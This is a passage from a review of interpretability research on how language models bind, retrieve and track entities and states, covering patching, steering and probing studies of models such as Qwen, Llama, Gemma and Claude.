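A similarity of .95 describes averages over many patched runs and covers only the candidate answers in the list, so it doesn't mean that the formula predicts 95% of individual answers. On the music and sports tasks, the similarities for Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B were between .92 and .96.

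### Filler text and the middle of long contexts

To make the lists more like ordinary text, Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler such as "this is a known fact" between the groups in the box task. The mixture of mechanisms in Gemma-2-2B barely changed at first, even when the text was ten times as long. With more filler, the lexical mechanism weakened, while the positional mechanism and the near misses around it gained slightly. At 10,000 tokens, the model had almost no usable information about position for the first half of the list, apart from the first group, but kept more for the second half.

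They suggest that this could help explain the "lost in the middle" effect. Liu and colleagues found in 2023 that models answering questions from several documents did better when the relevant document was near the beginning or end than in the middle. If the lexical signal fades in long texts and the positional signal is imprecise in the middle, a model has less information for finding the answer there. This is still a hypothesis, because the filler experiment measured which signal determined the model's answer after a patch, not which questions the model got wrong without one. The loss of the lexical signal also covered most of the first half of the list, which isn't quite the middle.

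The effect persists in some newer models. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) put a school math problem at the end or in the middle of up to 64,000 tokens of other text, with 50 problems per condition. When the other text consisted of solved math problems, MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the problems at the end and 8% of those in the middle at the longest length, while DeepSeek-V3.2 did equally well in both places. Among four newer models, accuracy differed by at most 6 percentage points between the two places for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6, but was 32 points lower in the middle for MiMo-V2.5-Pro. When the surrounding problems were given without solutions, all four did worse in the middle, by 16 to 56 points.

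The errors suggest that models confuse similar items more than they forget them. Among the five older models, 76% of wrong answers in the middle matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% at the end. Some of these errors may come from uncertainty about which problem to solve, a difficulty that doesn't arise with the question "What does Tim love?"

A rival explanation starts from the architecture. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, measured how strongly each position in a text can influence the final vector, and found a U-shaped profile even in networks with no training. With random weights, attention spreads about evenly over all earlier tokens. The first tokens enter every later average, and the next layer averages those averages again, so early tokens reach the end of the text by many more paths. For $H$ layers of attention without residual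 connections, the influence of a position at a fraction $x$ of the text is

$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

With three layers, this is about 10.6 at 1% of the way through, 0.24 halfway and 0 at the end. Residual connections then add a spike at the last token, because they carry its vector directly up through the layers. An untrained 24-layer Qwen2 network had this profile with or without its positional encoding, and the trained version kept the broad U shape. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) derives similar profiles from the same components plus positional encoding, and matches them to measured influence in 30 combinations of models and datasets.

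Chowdhury acknowledges that the measure isn't retrieval accuracy. The formula also depends only on the number of layers and the relative position in the text, so it can't explain why positional information becomes less precise when a text of fixed length contains more groups. An architectural bias toward the two ends and confusion among many bindings could both contribute. Training and the task also matter. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that the effect varies with the model, the length and the task, and can be marginal in practical document retrieval.

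### Later tests of the three mechanisms

Lee and colleagues decomposed the queries and keys in Llama-3.1-8B and found that order and item identity occupied separate directions. This partly supports the account above, since order and identity correspond to the positional and lexical mechanisms. Together they left part of the attention scores unexplained, and the analysis didn't look for a reflexive pointer.

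The largest follow-up, *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026), repeated the patching test on 22 open-weight models from eight families, with 1.7 to 72 billion parameters, using 20 groups and all ten tasks. All three mechanisms appeared again, but their balance differed between two kinds of model. Thirteen of the models encode position in every layer by rotating queries and keys, a method called RoPE, as do all nine models in the original study. The remaining nine of the 22 are hybrids, which vary the rotation between layers or leave it out of some. The positional mechanism was the most common in every RoPE model, and the lexical or reflexive mechanism was the most common in every hybrid. The table gives the percentage of patched answers for five of the models.

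| Model | Type | Positional | Lexical | Reflexive | Unknown | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | RoPE | 46.0 | 8.4 | 16.4 | 21.9 | 7.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RoPE | 24.1 | 23.1 | 17.4 | 27.4 | 8.0 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hybrid | 18.6 | 16.1 | 21.9 | 40.6 | 2.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Hybrid | 20.9 | 19.7 | 42.5 | 14.5 | 2.4 |
| Gemma-4-12B | Hybrid | 12.7 | 15.1 | 25.4 | 6.5 | 40.3 |

The "unknown" answers, which match none of the predictions, make the boundary between the two kinds less clear. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that these answers clustered around the copied place. If they are all near misses of the positional mechanism and count toward it, SmolLM3-3B would rely more on position than Llama-3.1-8B. The Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 models with 12 billion parameters or more would still rely mainly on the other two mechanisms.

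A comparison of small models gives better evidence about the cause. Enouen and Galhotra tested three versions of a 665-million-parameter model that Qiao and colleagues had trained with the same settings. The first used RoPE and attention to the whole text in every layer. The second limited half of its layers to a window of 128 tokens. The third had the same windows but used no positional encoding in the layers that attend to the whole text. On the box task, the ratio of positional answers to lexical and reflexive ones was .30 for the first model, .40 for the second and .14 for the third. So the shift came from removing RoPE from the remaining layers, not from the windows alone.

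This may be because the version with RoPE confined to the windows represents a group's place in the list less well, and so relies more on the objects. A linear probe could read the place with 82.7% accuracy in that version, compared with 94.8% in the RoPE version, but could read the object paired with each box about 99% of the time in both. However, all three small models already favored the lexical mechanism on this task.

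The version with confined RoPE was much better at finding several values stored under one key in a 16,000-token text, scoring 80.8% against 35.0% for the RoPE version. But it was worse at picking out one key among four similar ones, scoring 57.4% against 84.6% when the keys shared two of their four words. Enouen and Galhotra attribute this trade-off to the shift in mechanisms. That can't be the whole explanation, because the version with windows and RoPE throughout also fell to 75.4% without shifting toward the lexical mechanism.

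The three mechanisms may not cover every model architecture. Enouen and Galhotra also tested three models that use other ways of carrying information forward in place of most attention layers. In two of them, RecurrentGemma-2B and Granite-4.0-H-1B, nearly half of the answers matched none of the three mechanisms' predictions.

Other tasks can involve different mixtures. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, studied texts that introduce a technician as "they", then mention a customer as "she", and then ask for the technician's pronoun. The model can retrieve the pronoun that the text binds to the technician ("they"), repeat the most recent one ("she") or follow a stereotype about technicians ("he"). In ten models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, no single mechanism explained the choices, but a weighted mixture of the three accounted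 for 91% to 99.5% of the models' behavior. The signals conflict in the text itself, without any patch, and models make mistakes. Gautam and colleagues found in 2024 that adding one sentence about another person lowered accuracy by 34% on a task where people make almost no errors.

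## Interventions on stored information about the previous entity

In "Alice is tall. Bob is cool," a model can find Alice's height at her own tokens. Bob's tokens hold a second copy, which the multi-slot probe could read from the prior-entity slot. Bogdan and Lindsey ran four experiments on Qwen3-32B to test whether the model uses this copy. Two required relational inference (answering a question about how two characters relate), and two required explicit retrieval (answering a direct question about one character).

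All four used lists of six characters with one-word traits, and each used 200 trials. Four of the characters matter here: "Alice is tall. Bob is cool. Carol is funny. David is brave." The researchers wrote the start of the model's reply so that its next token had to be the answer, then measured how an intervention changed the scores of the possible answers.

### Who came after Alice?

Many language models have induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If a text has mentioned "John Smith" and "John" appears again, an induction head makes "Smith" more likely. Bogdan and Lindsey suspected that something similar happens with whole descriptions. If Bob's tokens record that the previous character is Alice, the model can use that record to find Bob when a user asks who came after Alice.

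To test this, they made a source text in which Alice and Carol trade places, so that David comes after Alice: "Carol is funny. Bob is cool. Alice is tall. David is brave." They copied the vectors for Bob's and David's sentences, at all four tokens of each and in every layer, into the run on the original list. The two sentences have the same words in both lists but follow different characters. After the patch, Bob's tokens contain a record of Carol, and David's contain a record of Alice. A model that relies on these records should shift from "Bob" toward "David", and Qwen did.

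Patching only the keys had a larger effect than patching only the values, as expected if the model searches for the previous character. The keys at David's tokens determine whether attention selects those tokens, while the values supply his name, which is the same in both lists.

Patching Alice's and Carol's own sentences also had a large effect. This doesn't necessarily mean the model has a separate way to find the answer, because later tokens can copy information from the patched ones. But it could have one, such as finding Alice's place in the list and then looking up the next place. The experiment shows that the record on Bob's tokens contributes to the answer, but not how much the answer depends on it.

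### Do any neighbors have opposite traits?

In the conflict test, the user asked whether any adjacent characters had opposite traits, such as optimistic and pessimistic. None of the lists contained such a pair, so the right answer was "no". Bogdan and Lindsey tried to get a "yes" by changing only the information about Alice stored in Bob's tokens.

They used steering, because a patch from "Alice is uncool. Bob is cool" could have carried over a conflict that the model had already registered at "cool". They ran the model on 1,000 lists with random traits and averaged the vectors at trait words that followed a character with trait $x$:

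$$v^{\text{prior}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{p,i}\left[h_{p,i} \mid x_{p,i-1} = x\right]$$

Here $h_{p,i}$ is the vector at the trait word of character $i$ in list $p$, and $x_{p,i-1}$ is the trait of the character before. Few of the averaged vectors come from real conflicts, because the traits are random, so the average should mostly reflect the previous character's trait. At Bob's word "cool", the researchers then added

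$$\Delta^{\text{prior}} = \lambda\left(v^{\text{prior}}(\text{uncool}) - v^{\text{prior}}(\text{tall})\right), \qquad \lambda = 0.1$$

The steering removes "the previous character is tall" and adds "the previous character is uncool". Its strength $\lambda$ is small because it is applied in every layer and the changes build up. When the steering was stronger and the model could reason freely, its output described Bob's own trait as "unknown".

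Bogdan and Lindsey compared two places to add the vector. Adding it to the input of the MLP layers made "yes" more likely, and adding its reverse made "yes" less likely. Adding it to the keys and values of the trait word didn't make the model detect a conflict. They conclude that the MLP layers at Bob's trait word combine "the previous character is uncool" from one slot with "the current character is cool" from the other and compute that the two conflict.

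In another test, steering at Alice's own trait word made "yes" more likely with both the vector and its reverse. This suggests that steering disrupted the model generally rather than changing her trait. Steering an MLP's input leaves the rest of the residual stream unchanged, so Bob's tokens may still have copied the original trait from it.

Another control would make the conflict result more convincing. A direction that favors the answer "yes" regardless of conflict would also raise "yes" when added and lower it when subtracted. To test for this, the researchers could add the same vector at David's word "brave", which isn't the opposite of "uncool". If "yes" rose only when the vector was added at "cool", the effect would have to come from the combination of the two traits.

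### Is anyone tall, and who is it?

In the presence test, the model must say whether the list contains a tall character. In the target text Alice is funny and nobody is tall, so the correct answer is "no". In the source text Alice is tall. Patching Alice's tokens from the source made the model more likely to say "yes". Patching Bob's tokens had almost no effect, even though the new vectors came from a run in which the character before Bob was tall.

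In the name test, the model completes "The tall character is named". In the target text Alice is tall and Carol is funny, and the source text swaps their traits. When Bogdan and Lindsey patched Alice's and Carol's sentences, the answer moved toward "Carol". Patching Bob's and David's sentences didn't change the answer, although David's tokens came from a run in which the character before him was tall.

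The paper also mentions an experiment, not reported in full, in which the model was asked to recite a whole list while it was steered with prior-entity directions. It still recited the original list.

### Whether the model merely prefers another source

A patching experiment can give a null result even when the patched information is relevant. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that most interpretability experiments rely on a counterfactual idea of causation, in which the effect would not have happened without the cause. This idea fails under overdetermination, when two causes are each sufficient for the same effect. The effect remains if only one of them is removed, so an experimenter who tests them one at a time will miss both.

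The name test is open to this objection because, after the patch at Bob's and David's tokens, Alice's own tokens still bind "tall" to Alice. A model that uses both sources but prioritizes a character's own tokens would still answer "Alice".

Backup components of this kind exist. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studied GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. It treats three of them, called name movers, as the primary heads, and earlier work had identified eight others as backups. Ranking heads by the damage from removing each one alone puts the backups near the bottom, while ranking them by how much their importance grows once the name movers are removed puts the backups near the top. The first ranking scores 0.60 at identifying the backups and the second scores 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

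A similar test of the prior-entity slot would erase "tall" from Alice's tokens while keeping the vectors at Bob's tokens fixed. If the model could still name Alice as the tall character, it would probably be using the copy at Bob's tokens. Patching that copy would then show whether the answer depends on it.

The presence test already comes close to this. In its target text, Alice's own tokens represent her as funny, which is no evidence against someone else being tall. No character's own tokens contain "tall", so a model that used the prior-entity slot as a fallback would be expected to use it here. The presence test is therefore much better evidence than the name test that the model doesn't use this slot for explicit retrieval.

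Later components might have canceled the effect of the patch. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reviews several cases in which other parts of a network offset the removal of a component, including the "Hydra effect" in Chinchilla 7B. It argues that some of this apparent repair is an opposing effect already present in the intact model. But compensation is often only partial, as Hu and colleagues note, so it would usually leave some effect on the scores. Reducing the effect to virtually zero would require almost exact cancellation.

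Bogdan and Lindsey measured scores, so they would also have detected an effect too small to change the answer. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) reports such an effect in Qwen2-Audio, a model that processes speech. Replacing part of the model's internal information about a speaker's emotion shifted the scores toward the new emotion by 0.19 but rarely changed the answer.

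### Whether the intervention could have worked

Before drawing conclusions from a null result, researchers need a positive control, which is a case where the same method does have an effect. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) set out to test whether a candidate answer that a probe could read early in a model's reasoning controlled the final answer. For its positive control, the study first steered the model toward a different candidate at the place where the model states its answer. This changed none of 400 answers, so the paper declared the planned experiment uninterpretable.

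Bogdan and Lindsey's controls worked. Patching Alice's tokens changed the answers in both retrieval tests, and patching Bob's and David's tokens changed the answer to "Who came after Alice?" But that last question depends on the previous character's name, while both retrieval tests depend on the previous character's trait. The probe did decode previous traits, but at the ends of sentences in much longer descriptions. The model might be less likely to copy Alice's trait to Bob's tokens in a three-word sentence.

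The conflict test makes this less of a worry. Its steering vectors are averages of vectors from short lists. If the vector at "cool" didn't depend on whether the character before Bob was tall or uncool, the averages would differ only by noise, and steering with them shouldn't have had the predicted effect. So the vectors from short lists seem to contain some trace of the previous trait. Training a probe on the same tokens that the researchers patched would show how strong the trace is.

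Even a well-controlled null result applies only to the question the model was answering. Mueller adds that when one event causes a second and the second causes a third, the third may not depend on the first. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who survives by ducking. The boulder made the hiker duck, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, the copy of Alice's trait may change what the MLP layers compute at Bob's tokens without changing the answer to "Is anyone tall?" The conflict test suggests that the model uses the copy, and the presence test doesn't rule this out.

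Other studies have also decoded information from places where changing it had no effect. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct and how confident the model would say it was. The probes worked in many places, including some where steering or patching didn't affect the stated confidence. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split activations into features with a sparse autoencoder and compared the features a probe relied on with those that most affected the model's choice between "true" and "false". Changing many of the probe's features altered only the probe's output, though some also affected the model.

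### One model, short lists and no written reasoning

The intervention results come from Qwen3-32B. The probe found the same two slots in a smaller Qwen model and a larger Llama model, but that doesn't show that those models use them the same way. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that the newest commercial models, which did best on the test with two facts attached to one word, might use the prior-entity slot more.

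The model also doesn't need the copy to answer direct questions about these lists, because it can use the character's own sentence. The copy on Bob's tokens is much more useful for answering "Who came after Alice?" The pattern may therefore reflect which source is convenient for each task, rather than a general inability to use prior-entity information for explicit retrieval. A text in which the model could not attend to the original tokens would test this more directly.

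None of the experiments let the model reason in writing before it answered. Written reasoning could change what the slots contain. A model that needs to compare Alice with David, who are not neighbors in the list, can write Alice's description and then David's right after it. At David's new tokens, David would then be the current entity and Alice the previous one. Bogdan and Lindsey raise this possibility but didn't test it. Their results therefore concern what the model can do in a single step, and the same limits may not apply to its final answer after written reasoning.

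### The comparison with blindsight

Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that steering the prior-entity slot produces something similar to blindsight. People with blindsight have damage to the brain's visual system and can guess where an object is better than chance, while reporting that they see nothing there. Similarly, the injected trait can make the model report a conflict, but the model doesn't seem able to report the trait itself. They warn that the comparison may be too anthropomorphic.

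The recitation experiment is the closest match to blindsight, because it used prior-entity steering and the model still recited the original traits. The other experiments match less well. A blindsight patient can't report the object at all, whereas Qwen can easily report Alice's real trait from her own tokens. Its only failure is not reporting the copy when the experimenters have made it disagree with the original. The division in Qwen also isn't between speech and action, because "Yes, there is a conflict" and "Bob came after Alice" are verbal answers that draw on the prior-entity slot. The experiments separate questions about a relation from questions about one character, and they don't test awareness.

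### Which representations a model can put into words

A larger Anthropic study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), looked for the general difference between information a model can report and information it uses but cannot report. The study introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, and applied it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Jack Lindsey worked on both this study and the one on slots.

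The J-lens measures how a small change to a vector at one layer would affect the words the model produces, now or later in the text. For very small changes, a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian gives the effect on the final layer. The Jacobian for a single text would partly reflect what that text happens to require. Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged it over 1,000 texts and over all pairs of a position $t$ and a position $t'$ that is the same or later:

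$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t' \ge t,\,\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

To read a vector $h_\ell$, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's own last step, in which the matrix $W_U$ turns a final vector into a score for each token:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The result is a ranked list of tokens that the vector generally makes the model more likely to produce. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) relates this list mathematically to the best linear prediction of the model's upcoming output and works out how nonlinear effects make the two differ.

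The lens also gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of vectors that can be built from a small number of these directions, usually 25 at most. The part of a vector in the J-space typically accounts for less than 10% of the vector's variation.

Researchers tested whether the small J-space part of Claude's internal representations matters for verbal report. They asked Claude to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then to name it. Before Claude answered, they replaced the internal representation of its choice with that of another item. Replacing only the J-space part put the new item among Claude's five most likely answers 59% of the time. Replacing only the rest did so 5% of the time at the same strength, even though the rest contained about 93% of the variation. When the researchers also stopped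 the new concept from entering the J-space in later layers, the effect of replacing the rest fell to zero.

The J-space also affects answers that require an unstated step. When Claude is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answers "8", and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. Replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changes the answer to "6".

Other tasks use the same information without relying on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages in one language and replaced the J-lens direction for that language with the direction for another. The table shows the results of replacing "Spanish" with "French" for a Spanish passage.

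| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language (it contains a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

The pattern was similar across eight passages. The name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often in all the tasks, so finding a concept in the J-space doesn't prove that the current task depends on it. In the last row, Claude noticed the foreign sentence and said so, apparently without using the J-space's record of the main language, so a task doesn't necessarily depend on that record just because Claude can answer it aloud.

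Sometimes information enters the J-space only when a question requires it. To continue a text with fixed line lengths, Claude must track the number of characters in each line. As it did so, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the directions that represent numbers in the forties for those that represent numbers in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. Gurnee and colleagues also compare this with blindsight, since the line length affects what Claude writes without being reportable. Unlike a patient with blindsight, however, Claude can make the information reportable when asked.

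Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability work at Google DeepMind, replicated the study's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), he writes that he finds the evidence for a shared internal workspace persuasive. But he expects the lens to miss some concepts and wrongly flag others, partly because it can only identify concepts that correspond to single tokens.

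### Whether the prior-entity slot lies outside the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues see a parallel between their results and the two slots. In both cases, a model represents the same information in two forms and can report it from only one. If the parallel is exact, the representation of "the current character is tall" should lie largely in the J-space, and that of "the previous character is tall" largely outside it.

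The prior-entity slot helps the model answer "Who came after Alice?", which complicates this because such questions seem closer to the flexible tasks that needed the J-space than to continuing a passage. The results could still be consistent if the record of Alice on Bob's tokens stays outside the J-space and helps attention find Bob, and only Bob's name then enters the J-space. In the conflict test, the MLP layers could likewise put only the conclusion that there is a conflict into a reportable form.

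A later experiment supports this kind of division for another sort of binding. The J-lens produces a list of concepts without indicating how they fit together, so "the doctor treated the nurse" and "the nurse treated the doctor" could give the same list. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin et al., 2026) tested whether the J-space nevertheless contains who did what to whom. The experiment used Qwen3.6-27B and two Gemma 3 models, and varied the grammar and word order so that neither revealed the roles. A linear probe identified each character's role almost perfectly from the full residual stream, but it did worse from the J-space part alone than from a random part of the stream with the same number of dimensions.

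They then steered along a direction that distinguishes the person who acts from the person acted on. They applied the same steering to sentences in which the doctor treats someone and sentences in which someone treats the doctor, to distinguish a change in binding from a general push toward naming one person. A general push shifts the scores for "doctor" equally in both, whereas a change in binding should narrow the gap between them. Steering changed which person two of the three models named, but it changed the gap no more than control directions did. These models can therefore answer questions about roles even though the roles are hard to find in the J-space.

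Removing the ten most active J-lens directions damaged binding in Gemma-3-27B-IT but caused no damage specific to binding in the other two models. Dawlah and colleagues removed these directions at only one layer, so later layers could have rebuilt the missing content. Gurnee and colleagues prevented this in their own tests by holding the relevant parts of the J-space fixed.

Researchers could test the parallel directly with Bogdan and Lindsey's steering vectors. They could split $v^{\text{prior}}(\text{tall})$ and the matching vector for the current character into a J-space part and a remainder, then repeat the presence and conflict tests with each part. Anthropic has released code for the lens, and Qwen3-32B has open weights. If the prior-entity vector had as large a J-space part as the current-entity vector, the parallel would fail, and something else would have to explain why Qwen doesn't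 use the prior-entity vector to answer "Is anyone tall?"

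## Interventions on changing situations: adding, moving and removing objects

Most of the interventions so far used texts in which nothing changes. If a text says that a hat is in Box 3 and is later moved to Box 5, a model can answer a question about Box 5 in two ways. It can update a record of the situation as it reads, so that its vectors already represent the hat as being in Box 5 before the question comes. Or it can wait until the question comes and work out the answer from both sentences.

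Because of the causal mask, a model that updates its record has to store the new situation in later tokens, such as the period after the move. A model that waits for the question avoids this work for boxes nobody asks about, but it then has to combine all the relevant changes.

### Early probes of changing states

Some of the first evidence that language models update their representations as a situation changes came from Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*. They studied BART and T5, transformers with one network (the encoder) that reads the input and another (the decoder) that writes the output. Some of their texts describe seven beakers of colored liquids, then give a series of instructions to drain, pour or mix them. After training the models on such texts, they trained a linear probe to predict each beaker's final contents from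 the model's representations of the words that first described it. The probe was right for about 75% of beakers in both models, compared with 62.7% for a baseline that assumes nothing changed.

They also intervened on the encoder's vectors, using two texts that start with the same beakers. The first text drains the first beaker, and the second text drains the second beaker. They replaced the vectors for the second beaker in the first text with those from the second text, so that both beakers should seem empty. The instructions T5 wrote were consistent with both beakers being empty 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% in the unpatched runs. BART reached 57.7%, up from 20.4% and 16.1%.

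Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, reanalyzed the probe results and found that most of the cases were easy. In 62.7% of all cases, the beaker's contents were the same as at the start. In another 24.9%, the beaker had become empty, which can be inferred from an instruction like "Drain the fourth beaker" without knowing what was in it. The probe was right in 86.8% of these easy cases and in only 3.1% of the rest. The intervention has a similar weakness, since it involved only drained beakers. It shows that the encoder's record of an emptied beaker affects the output, but not that the model can follow a longer series of changes.

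### The box task

Kim and Schuster designed the box task to remove these shortcuts. A text describes seven boxes with up to three objects each, then up to 12 operations that put objects into a box, take them out or move them to another box. The model then completes a sentence such as "Box 2 contains". Its answer counts as correct only if it names every object in the box and no others. The objects are chosen at random, and no operation simply empties a box, so individual words don't reveal the answer.

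Kim and Schuster split the scores by how many operations affected the box. When there were none, a model could answer correctly by copying the initial description. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) splits its results the same way for this reason. In the 2023 tests, GPT-3 and Flan-T5 mostly repeated the initial description even when the contents had changed. GPT-3.5 did better and was still right more than a quarter of the time after seven operations. Kim and Schuster suspected that its training on code helped, because writing correct code requires keeping track of variables.

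### The attention heads that find an object

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, looked for the parts of Llama-7B that solve the box task when there are no operations. The model reads seven facts such as "The apple is in Box F" and then completes "Box F contains the". They used path patching, which replaces only what one component passes to another and so can trace a route from head to head. It led them to a circuit of 72 attention heads (out of 1,024) in four groups:

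1. At "F" in the description, *structure readers* collect information from that part of the text.
2. At "F" in the question, *position detectors* attend to the earlier "F" and pick up the object's place in the list.
3. At the last token, *position transmitters* copy this place from the "F" in the question.
4. Also at the last token, *value fetchers* use the place to attend to "apple" and raise its score.

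To check what the position detectors and transmitters carry, Prakash and colleagues copied the outputs of these heads from a text that asks about its third box into the model's run on a second text. The model then named the third object in the second text's list, although the two texts shared no objects or box labels. This fits the ordering IDs described earlier, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues later found that models also use other signals in long lists. The role of the structure readers is less certain, because patching revealed no specific function and their name only describes where they attend.

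The 72 heads were enough for the task. When the researchers replaced the output of every other head with its average over many texts, accuracy stayed at the full model's 66%. Random sets of 72 heads scored 0%.

They then tested versions of Llama-7B that had been trained further (fine-tuned). Fine-tuning on conversations barely changed accuracy (67%), but two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic reached 82%. In the arithmetic versions, the original 72 heads alone scored 72% to 73%, so they still accounted for most of the ability. A new search in these versions found 175 heads, including nearly all the original ones, and the groups of heads had the same functions as before.

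Copying the value fetchers' outputs from a version fine-tuned on arithmetic into the original model raised its performance to the fine-tuned version's level. This isn't very surprising, since these outputs already contain the answer. But copying the position transmitters' outputs, which mainly carry the object's position, also helped considerably. So the fine-tuning seems to have improved an existing retrieval mechanism instead of creating a new one.

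### Probing for a running record of the boxes

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) returns to the full task, with up to 12 operations. It mainly studies CodeLlama-13B, a Llama model trained further on code, and repeats parts of the work on Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-2-2B.

Two main sets of linear probes were trained on CodeLlama's vector for the last token before the answer. The first set predicted which of the seven boxes, if any, contained each object. The second predicted only whether each object was in the box the question asked about. For objects mentioned in the text, the first set's accuracy stayed below 0.3 (chance is about 0.12), while the second set's reached about 0.9 (chance is 0.5). If the vector contained a complete record of the situation, the first set should have done much better.

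The figure of 0.9 somewhat overstates how well the probes work, because most mentioned objects are not in the queried box and "no" is usually right. The probes found 63% of the objects that were in the box, and 57% of the objects they predicted to be there were there. At the box number in the question, two words earlier, these figures were 36% and 9%. The model therefore seems to gather the box's contents at the very end.

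The last token may be a poor place to look for a complete record, since the question has already singled out one box. Tang and colleagues also tried the period after the final operation, but the probes did worse there. Each operation's sentence may instead store the current contents of the boxes it affects. Probes at the box numbers in those sentences found 29% of the contents, and only 13% of the objects they reported were correct. But the researchers ran this test only on the final layer, which mostly serves to predict the next word, so a middle layer might contain more.

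A probe could best recover a box's earlier contents and its final contents in about the same layers. If the model applied the operations one after another at the last token, with each layer building on the result of the one before, the earlier contents should appear in earlier layers and the final contents in later ones. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model collects the relevant information in parallel.

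The models often failed the task, which limits what these results can show. The probes used prompts without worked examples, and in this format Llama-3.1-70B named the full contents correctly only 26% to 56% of the time, depending on the number of operations. With two worked examples, it was right 57% to 91% of the time. CodeLlama did much worse in both formats. A model that usually gives the wrong contents is less likely to have an accurate record of them, so repeating the probing with worked examples in the prompt would be useful.

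### Adding an object

"Put the watch into Box 1" means much the same as "The watch is in Box 1", and CodeLlama processes the two similarly. For each kind of sentence, path patching found four groups of heads with roles like those in Prakash and colleagues' circuit. The two circuits shared many heads at the last token but few at the box numbers. Even so, the heads that link an object to its box were largely interchangeable between the circuits.

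The circuits also use the same directions to pass on an object's place, whether the object appears in the initial description or is added later. Tang and colleagues searched for the directions that carry this information for objects in the initial description. Patching only these directions redirected answers about added objects equally well. Directions found using added objects also worked for objects in the initial description.

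A model that can find each object separately may still give an incomplete answer. If Box 1 already contained a peach, the model should name both the peach and the watch. The first word of CodeLlama's answer was usually one of the correct objects, but the model rarely listed both the old and the new contents, and only 19% of its full answers were correct.

### A marker that removes an object everywhere

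Removals are harder to study because a correctly removed object doesn't appear in the answer, so there is nothing there to trace. Tang and colleagues therefore compared each object's score with and without a sentence such as "Remove the jar from Box 2". Adding the sentence raised the scores of most objects in the text, probably because it helped the model recognize the task. The jar's score rose less, so it dropped relative to the other objects' scores. This relative drop also occurred, but was smaller, when the question was about a box other than the one that had held the jar.

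The researchers suspected that the model attaches a removal marker to the object. Probes detected that the jar had been removed from Box 2 both at the word "jar" in the removal sentence and at the box number. The researchers then erased the directions these probes used. Erasing them at "jar" in an early layer made the model name the jar again, but erasing them at the box number did not. Pushing the vector at the box number toward "the jar is still in the box" also failed to bring the jar back.

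The box number carries readable information about which object left which box, but the model doesn't seem to use it when answering. It uses the marker at the object's name instead. In these sentences the name comes before the box number, so the causal mask prevents the marker from depending on the box. Testing sentences such as "From Box 2, remove the jar" would show whether this word order is why removal applies in every box.

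The original box task doesn't expose this problem. Each object appears in only one box and every removal is valid, so removing the object everywhere gives the same answer as removing it from the right box. Tang and colleagues wrote new texts in which the two differ. In one, a pill is in Box 0 and a hat is in Box 3, and the text continues "Remove the hat from Box 0. Box 3 contains the". Box 0 has no hat, so nothing should change and the answer should be "hat". The marker leads to a different result:

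1. In the description, the model ties the hat to Box 3.
2. At "hat" in the removal sentence, it attaches the removal marker before it has read "Box 0".
3. At "Box 0", it may record which box the command is about, but the experiments suggest that this record doesn't affect the answer.
4. At the question, the model can retrieve "hat" through its tie to Box 3, but the marker lowers the hat's score and another object can win.

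A person might take the command as a slip for "Box 3" and also conclude that the hat is gone. Two other kinds of text avoid this ambiguity. In one, Box 0 and Box 3 each contain a pill, and only the pill in Box 0 is removed. In the other, a peach is removed from Box 1 and then put in Box 0. For 300 texts of each kind, the table shows how often each model wrongly left the object out and how often erasing the marker in the best single layer corrected the error.

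| Text | Model | Object wrongly left out (%) | Errors repaired (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from a box without the object | CodeLlama-13B | 84 | 66 |
| | Llama-3.1-70B | 49 | 59 |
| Same kind of object in two boxes | CodeLlama-13B | 56 | 73 |
| | Llama-3.1-70B | 27 | 74 |
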